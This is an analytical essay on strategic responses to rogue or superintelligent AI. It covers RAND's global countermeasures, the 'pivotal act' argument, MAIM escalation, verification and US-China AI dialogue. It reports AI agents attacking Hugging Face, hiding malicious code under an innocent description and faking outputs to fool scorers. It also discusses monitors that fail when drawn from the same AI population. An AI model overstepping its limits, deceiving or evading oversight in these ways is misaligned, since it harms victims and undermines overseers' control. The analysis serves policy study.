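*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) covers the worst case in the second column, in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens the survival of the US government or of humanity. It considers only measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

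| Option | Purpose | Collateral damage | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear detonations at high altitude | Damage the electronics the AI runs on | Loss of power and communications, and perhaps nuclear retaliation | Ordinary buildings shield equipment, and nobody can know the effect without trying it |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and infrastructure | The network has too many alternative routes, and a shutdown would not remove the AI |
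| Specialised AI tools | Compete with the AI for computing power, or hunt down its copies | The tools might themselves get out of control | They exist only as an idea |

The first option could quickly turn a fight against an AI back into a confrontation between states. As an extreme example, Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. This would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Delaney also put this act at the top of his list of things China might do to the United States. A government trying to save everyone from an AI could therefore reach the highest rung of the escalation ladder against several countries at once.

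Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable answer, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing the situation matters most. This pessimism about existing tools applies to the extreme case. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer says would probably be better where the targets are known. It also leaves out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though Vermeer considers these probably critical to any full strategy.

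Some of the planning has begun. Predd and colleagues ran an exercise four times in which participants played the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### The case for acting first

If nothing works well against a rogue AI once it has spread, there is a strong reason to stop it from being built. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a decisive step of this kind a "pivotal act", in which a group with a powerful, aligned AI prevents anyone else from building a misaligned one. His best-known example, from a 2022 essay, is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. He meant it to show how powerful the act would have to be, not as the plan he would choose.

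The argument has five premises:

1. A misaligned superintelligence would be a catastrophe for everyone, whoever built it.
2. The number of groups able to build one will grow.
3. Persuasion and law will not stop all of them.
4. One group will have an AI that is strong enough to stop the others and safe enough to use.
5. No less drastic measure would protect the world in time.

If all five are true, that group should act before a careless project succeeds.

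The argument depends heavily on the second premise. If each capable project had a 2% chance per year of losing control of a superintelligence, one project would have an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. With five projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 64%. A developer that made its own system perfectly safe would remove only its own share of the risk.

The third premise is a political forecast. Yudkowsky himself later asked governments for a treaty, so he evidently thinks law is worth trying. The fourth premise looks the weakest. An AI able to disable every rival project would be among the most dangerous systems ever built, and its owners would have to trust it when they had the least experience with it. Yudkowsky has been very pessimistic about anyone managing this.

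There is at least one serious alternative to the fifth premise. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses protecting the world's critical systems well enough that a superintelligence trying to do harm would fail. This would also help against a state or company that used an obedient AI to seize power. It would be hard, and a defender who has never faced a superintelligence can't easily test whether the protection is good enough.

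### Races, mistakes and authority

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 that merely intending a pivotal act does harm, because other groups will distrust a developer that plans to shut them down by force. The problem is worse under MAIM, because a plan to disable every other AI project is hard to distinguish from the bid for dominance that states are supposed to sabotage. Rivals would have reason to attack the developer before it was ready, or to carry out their own pivotal act first.

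Supporters can reply that the race exists anyway and that the group could promise to do no more than stop dangerous projects. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a country with dominant AI might make such a promise, for instance by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its models are trained to follow. The paper warns that rivals might use the offer to extract further promises. It also acknowledges that training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, and that countries do not yet have methods for checking each other's AI. The group's rivals would therefore be relying mostly on its word.

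Rivalry may also make an AI system more likely to seek power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a system built to prevail over a powerful adversary has strong reasons to do so, and that its designers have reasons to encourage it. The paper accepts that states would train AI to favour their own interests even without a rivalry, so the extra risk from rivalry is hard to judge.

An AI enforcer could also wrongly flag a system as misaligned, as any other monitor could. The enforcer's owner might use an accusation to remove a competitor.

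The opposite mistake, leniency, has already occurred. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although that model had played a small part in the attack. Readers of a forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed to a footnote about an agent that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The AI analysing the record did not plainly call this deceptive, and a second AI's review of the case suggested that the first might have been too harsh. METR saw no sign that either was lying.

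*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* has a simple model of how this could get out of hand. An aligned AI gives up a share of resources, x, to humans, and a misaligned one keeps everything. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability q, and σ can be read as the penalty when they do. Misaligned systems spread if

σq < x

If the monitors come from the same AI population, they become less likely to detect misalignment as it spreads. When a share z of the population is misaligned, the chance of detection is q = q₀(1 − z), which gives a tipping point at z = 1 − x/(σq₀). With invented values of x = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and q₀ = 0.8, the tipping point is one half. Misaligned systems die out below the tipping point and take over above it. The obvious remedy is to use monitors of a different kind, including people, so that they don't all fail together.

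The last objection is that using force against another country's project is a political decision, and no one has given an AI or its developer the right to make it. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal partly meets this objection by leaving the decision to states under a treaty. An AI might then supply evidence or means, but not orders. However, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that a threat made through an AI agent may be believable only if no human can cancel it, so rival governments would have a reason to remove human control. A false alarm could then set off the threatened attack with nobody able to stop it.

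It isn't obvious what an aligned AI should do if its owner orders it to attack a project that the AI thinks is harmless. If it obeys, the safeguard is only as good as the owner. If it refuses, it acts on its own judgement about the use of force, which the objection was meant to prevent. Refusal still seems the safer error, because people can still make the attack themselves, while an attack may be impossible to undo.

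### A rung nobody chose

The attack on Hugging Face was not between rival countries, but Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says it would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A break-in by OpenAI's agents at a Chinese AI developer would presumably have caused one too. Beijing would have seen a large, coordinated intrusion that lasted for days, stole credentials and came from the computers of a leading American lab. If it also believed that Washington had adopted a policy like MAIM, sabotage would have been the natural explanation.

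It took more than a week to find out who was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but that it did not know which model was involved. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI did not know its agents were the attackers. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, when the two firms compared stolen credentials, which a Chinese and an American company might not have done. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* notes that a victim may have to make legally important decisions before it knows whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test.

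The model's country of origin would not have settled the matter either. Sherman (2026) reports in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese open model after American ones refused to handle the malicious code. Anyone can download such a model, so finding one among an attacker's tools is weak evidence of which government, if any, was involved.

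*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three questions that an investigator might otherwise confuse: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not settle the others. In the Hugging Face case, the system was OpenAI's and OpenAI researchers had launched the test, but nobody had commanded an attack. A state deciding whether to retaliate most needs to know who, if anyone, gave the command, and that is the hardest of the three to prove.

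International law is fairly clear that a state is responsible for an AI system run by its own forces. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's conduct, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. A state is responsible for a private company's conduct only if it had "effective control" over that conduct, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that even financing a group, equipping it and choosing its targets fell short of that. On this test, the United States would not be responsible for a runaway OpenAI agent. It might still have breached a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state, but in July even OpenAI did not know this was happening.

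The victim's government may take countermeasures only against a state that is responsible for a wrong, so it has an incentive to conclude that the attack was deliberate. The developer's liability is also unsettled. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox, who reports and who answers* (2026) finds the law unclear both on computer misuse offences and on who is responsible for an agent's acts. A developer can still be at fault for an attack it did not intend. OpenAI reports that on 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and were advised that they need not stop it.

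An intrusion of this kind, like the detonation at Kahn's rung 15, stays low on the ladder only if the victim accepts that it was an accident, and a guilty government would also say "our AI did it by itself." Suppose the victim starts out 90% sure that the intrusion was deliberate. An innocent rival would always call it an accident, and a guilty one might do so half the time. The claim then raises the victim's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 10% to 18%. If the rival also opens its records to foreign investigators, which an innocent state might do half the time and a guilty one only one time in twenty, the estimate rises to about 69%.

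Records are therefore worth much more than denials, but the agents had begun to interfere with the records too. METR found faked outputs in at least 96 of the records it examined. The fakes it noticed were small tests meant to fool the scorer, not human investigators, and METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. A foreign government would have even less reason to trust such records.

A rule that excused accidents would also give states a reason to stage them. Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language that holds a state responsible for an autonomous cyber weapon unless the state can show that the weapon was under adequate human control when deployed and then acted outside its programmed limits. They scored eleven documented state operations for human control, and none met their standard. The scores are illustrative, but a standard that strict would make it hard for a government to order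 sabotage and then blame the machine. The proposed language would not cover a private company's test that went wrong, because its definition includes only systems that a state has authorised.

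## How a climb could be limited, stopped or avoided

Kahn thought that de-escalating usually takes both sides, although either can keep a conflict going alone. A state that stops while its opponent carries on may lose. In a contest over AI, the target state would have to give something up, the coercing state would have to call off its threats, and each would want evidence that the other had done its part.

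The Cuban missile crisis ended with an exchange of concessions. Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and Kennedy's brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of the departing ships for the Americans to count. A government that halts an AI training run has no proof that is as easy to show its rivals.

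### What each side could offer

The target could offer to pause a training run, admit inspectors or accept a cap on its computing power.

| Offer | What the coercing state could check | How quickly the target could go back on it |
|---|---|---|
| Paused training run | Power use, which may not fall if the chips switch to other work | Hours |
| Inspection | Whatever the inspectors see at the sites they visit | Days, by expelling them |
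| Cap on computing power | The number of chips at known sites | Months, unless it has spare chips in storage |

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so the target could pause a run and later resume it from the latest copy with little loss. But a pause won't reassure the coercing state for long. Its main use would be to stop the contest for a few days while the two governments negotiated a better arrangement.

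Inspectors could find out what the chips were doing, but they might also learn trade secrets and the best way to attack the site. A cap is easier to check, but if developers' methods became twice as efficient every year, a cap set today would allow eight times as much effective computing power in three years.

In return, the coercing state has to promise not to climb again. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma: a threat works only if the target expects to escape punishment by complying. The earlier calculation about whether a target should give way treated compliance as worth nothing. Suppose instead that a target that complies keeps an AI programme worth G if the coercing state honours its promise, which happens with probability k. If the coercing state attacks anyway, the target loses the programme and suffers further harm C. Compliance is better than defiance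 if

kG − (1 − k)C > (1 − p)V − pC

where V is the value of superintelligence to the target and p is the chance that sabotage stops a defiant project. With invented values of V = 100, G = 40, C = 20 and p = 0.7, the target should comply only if it thinks the promise is more than 60% likely to hold. Tripling the harm to 60 lowers that figure to 48%. Doubling the value of what the target may keep lowers it to 36%. In this example, the coercing state gains more by narrowing its demands than by making its threats more frightening.

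The coercing state could also make its promise easier to believe. In his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, Karl Mueller notes that rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. The coercing state might release chips in monthly batches while inspections continued, so that neither side ever had much to gain by cheating. One side can sometimes start such an exchange alone. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same, and a treaty followed within two months.

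Covert sabotage is harder to come down from than export controls or bombing because nobody can see that it has stopped. The target may take the next ordinary failure in a training run as proof that the coercing state has broken a promise to stop. The coercing state could reveal what it had done and how, but it would be confessing to an attack and giving up methods it might want later. A contest that stayed secret and low on the ladder may therefore be harder to end than an open one.

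### Should states publish their ladders?

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several measures to keep MAIM from turning into a wider war. One is for AI powers to clarify the escalation ladder, so that none of them mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something worse. The paper compares this with nuclear rivals mapping each rung on the path to a launch. But Kahn's ladder was one analyst's list, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a shared one, which weakens the precedent.

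A published ladder could state the order of a government's responses, what would trigger them, or both. Publishing the order seems mostly helpful, but publishing the triggers is riskier. As Mueller points out, a rival can safely go right up to an explicit red line, when a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. Leaders also dislike committing themselves in advance, and American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats.

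A simple example shows when it is better for the coercing state to announce a limit and when it is better to leave the target guessing. Suppose a project can advance from 0 to 100, with the danger greatest at the end, and the target gains one unit from each step. The state can announce that it will attack any project that goes past 80. Or it can keep the limit secret, so that the target considers every point between 60 and 100 equally likely.

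| Target's loss if attacked | If the line is published at 80 | If the line is vague |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | Goes to 100 | Goes to 100 |
| 20 to 40 | Stops at 80 | Goes to 100 |
| Over 40 | Stops at 80 | Stops at 60 |

If the line that triggers an attack is vague, a target that greatly fears the attack is more likely to hold back, but one that could withstand it is more likely to gamble. A state that relies on mild sabotage should therefore prefer to publish its line. Because rivals may go right up to a published line, the state could draw it well short of the real danger, as MIRI would do by limiting chips.

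### Moving data centres and separating them

The paper also recommends building large data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos. This would keep city dwellers away from a strike. Some existing sites are not remote, including Colossus 2, which is in Memphis.

However, a strike that kills fewer people is also easier to order. Mueller mentions the opposite policy, in which a state places likely targets near civilians to make its threat to retaliate more believable. Under the rough rule for climbing, with the earlier invented figures for a conventional strike, an attack is worthwhile only if the coercing state puts its loss from the rival's success above 70. If remote siting cuts the chance of retaliation from 30% to 20% and halves the harm retaliation would do, the threshold falls to 30.

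Remote siting probably still saves lives. If it cut the deaths from a strike from 500 to 50, strikes would have to become more than ten times as likely for the policy to increase expected deaths, leaving aside the risk of a wider war. Using civilians as protection is also hard to defend morally.

The next measure is to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody bombs a data centre used only to serve customers. The paper suggests mutual observation in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. The United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Aerial photographs also couldn't show what the chips were being used for, so a developer would have to keep its research and its customer services in separate buildings and declare which was which. Some chips would then sit idle, because developers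 could no longer switch them between research and customer services.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, show that governments can make similar technologies easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, while space agencies kept rockets above ground to carry heavier loads. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to have features such as its own hardware, isolated networks or a digital watermark. They think companies would join to get government contracts and access to markets.

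Unlike MAIM, the cartel proposal separates military from civilian AI, but a private company could start an intelligence recursion for purely commercial reasons. The cartel might help rivals count each other's AI-enabled weapons without revealing which laboratory was close to superintelligence.

### Inspectors that keep secrets and switches that both sides hold

An AI inspector could report only whether a project was keeping its commitments, and the two governments could then erase it. That would be an advantage over human inspectors, who can't forget what they have seen. A single yes-or-no answer would reveal very little, but twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million, so an agreement would have to limit the questions as well as the answers.

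To make the AI inspector trustworthy, the governments could build it together from openly published parts, but each would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in it. The inspector might also be too lenient towards another AI, which METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggested could happen, and it could examine only the sites it was taken to. AI inspection therefore looks more useful for settling doubts about a known data centre than for finding an undeclared one.

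*Superintelligence Strategy* mentions joint off-switches only once, as a form of "multilateral maiming". The two countries could fit their chips with a mechanism that stops large training runs. The main choice would be whether one government could use it alone. Suppose each government has a 5% chance per year of trying to use the switch by mistake or in bad faith. If either can act alone, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown within ten years is 64%. If both must act, and their wrongful attempts are independent, the chance is about 2.5%.

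A switch that both governments must activate could help if control of an AI were lost, because both would presumably want to stop an AI that threatened everyone. It would be useless against a bid for dominance, since the state making the bid would refuse to cooperate. A switch that either government could activate alone would work against such a bid, but it would also let each cripple the other's AI industry in an unrelated crisis. Designing it to stop large training runs in both countries would discourage this, because a government that used it would also halt its own. The state leading the race might still refuse to accept the switch, because a state about to lose would have a stronger reason to use it. Even a well-designed switch would fail if the AI had already copied itself to chips the switch didn't control.

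### Three inspections or seven

The history of nuclear testing suggests how far two rivals might get with such measures. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspections on the ground. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

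Each government based its figure on how much doubt it could accept and how much spying it would tolerate in return, not on science. Suppose, for illustration, that instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year and that five were secret tests. Three inspections of randomly chosen tremors would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Seven is better, but the calculation gives no reason to treat 55% as enough and 28% as too low.

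In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection to verify, and both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years. An AI agreement could have a similar gap. It might cover enormous training runs that satellites can help find, but leave out research on better methods, which needs far fewer chips and may matter just as much.

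Daley describes a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A jointly run technical office would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

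This agreement would provide warning without limiting what either country could build, so both would give up less than under a cap. But it still depends on both wanting warning, and a leading country that expected a permanent advantage from getting there first would lose by announcing its progress. Better technology may not solve this, because a tool that is better at detecting violations is also better at working out secrets from the same records.

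Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic and say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, in which military and civilian uses are so similar and so intertwined that nobody can check compliance without exposing other secrets. States accepted international inspections of nuclear power stations partly because these revealed little about their armed forces. The argument is strong against inspecting models and training data, but weaker against counting chips or recording how much computation a run uses, which may reveal much less. Daley's agreement relies mainly on measures like these.

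### Restraint, resilience and riding it out

Mazarr would replace the threat to sabotage with a promise not to. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes that the United States and China formally commit themselves not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. He calls the full strategy Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four elements:

- restraint and reassurance, including cooperation on shared dangers such as AI-designed pathogens
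- the best possible intelligence on AI programmes in China and elsewhere
- enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind
- resilience, both of the AI industry and of society as a whole

Mazarr considers resilience the most important way to limit escalation. He wants the United States to hide, disperse, harden and defend parts of its AI industry, and to prepare the public and essential services for AI-assisted attacks. He argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because it depends on both sides being ready to disarm the other by striking first, which neither side could do under nuclear deterrence.

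He admits that promises alone won't be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. The elements of his proposal also work against each other if both countries adopt them, since each would hide its own AI projects while trying to see everything the other was doing. The proposal depends heavily on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If he is right, a small lead is tolerable and the promise is easy to keep. But if one country suddenly pulls far ahead, the other will be most tempted to break its promise when keeping it matters most.

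The AGI Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller has similar aims but doesn't depend on a forecast about speed. The United States would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons a rival might build. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States could start without China's agreement, which is a considerable advantage. But because the strategy doesn't try to change the pace of AI development, it offers little to a government whose main fear is that somebody will lose control of an AI.

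Both strategies conflict with MAIM's advice to leave AI projects exposed. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this advice with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept the superpowers vulnerable by limiting their missile defences, and suggests a similar understanding not to fortify data centres. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Mueller replies that a state can't maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. He also doubts that Washington could easily make the US AI industry vulnerable enough, since many private companies own it and many of its parts have substitutes. He prefers measures that avoid this trade-off, such as getting better at tracing cyberattacks, which threatens only those planning such attacks.

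Mueller also advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. This may be the easiest way to limit a climb, because a rival's willingness to escalate depends heavily on how much it thinks it would lose. In a chapter that supports the same policy, James Fearon argues that even AGI would be unlikely to make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. States could make such a strike harder still with decoys and better-protected communications. He also reports a suggestion to hide missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. Exaggeration is difficult to avoid, however, because AI companies attract investors by promising enormous changes, and they talk about AGI far more than governments do.

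Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, also in the collection, disagree about whether slower progress would be safer. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the long one when nobody knows how far a rival has got, so faster and more open progress might be safer. Brundage thinks haste is the danger, because competition makes companies and governments neglect safety. If Kreps is right, a pause without inspection could increase the danger by prolonging the uncertainty. A pause with inspection should address both concerns better.

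### Does restraint need a threat behind it?

*Superintelligence Strategy* objects that none of this will last without a credible threat of force, because states will break their treaties and some will start a recursion. Armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and each side would expect the other to cheat.

The Biological Weapons Convention gives this objection some support. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme for nearly two decades. But the treaty had no inspections. Until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, other governments had little more than suspicions and didn't know what to target, so a threat of force would have done little good.

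The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a counterexample. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty. The United States protested for years and made new arms agreements harder to get, but did not threaten to bomb the radar. In 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. Restraint did require a penalty, but the penalty was the loss of things Moscow wanted.

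The six-year delay in this precedent was acceptable for a radar, but a recursion might be over in a few months. An AI agreement would need penalties that started almost at once, such as cutting off chips or services, or releasing the other side from the same limits. These would probably deter a state that expected a modest gain from cheating, but they would do much less to deter one that expected to dominate the world. The paper's objection still applies in that case.

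### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk, but more about accidents and misuse than about limits. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from hostile non-state groups (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead.

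After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for incidents. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the relevant passages. The dialogue's name fits badly with Mueller's advice about exaggeration.

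In prepared remarks on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in charge of them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

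Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to approving whatever the computer recommends, and neither country can easily check what happens in the other's command posts.

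The incident channel is the most practical result so far. If a runaway American agent broke into a Chinese laboratory, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as sabotage. But someone would have to know about the incident to send the warning, and OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Beijing would also have to believe the warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not say who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

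A crisis channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, have long exchanged hourly test messages so that both governments know it works. Washington and Beijing could test the AI channel regularly too, before they need it.
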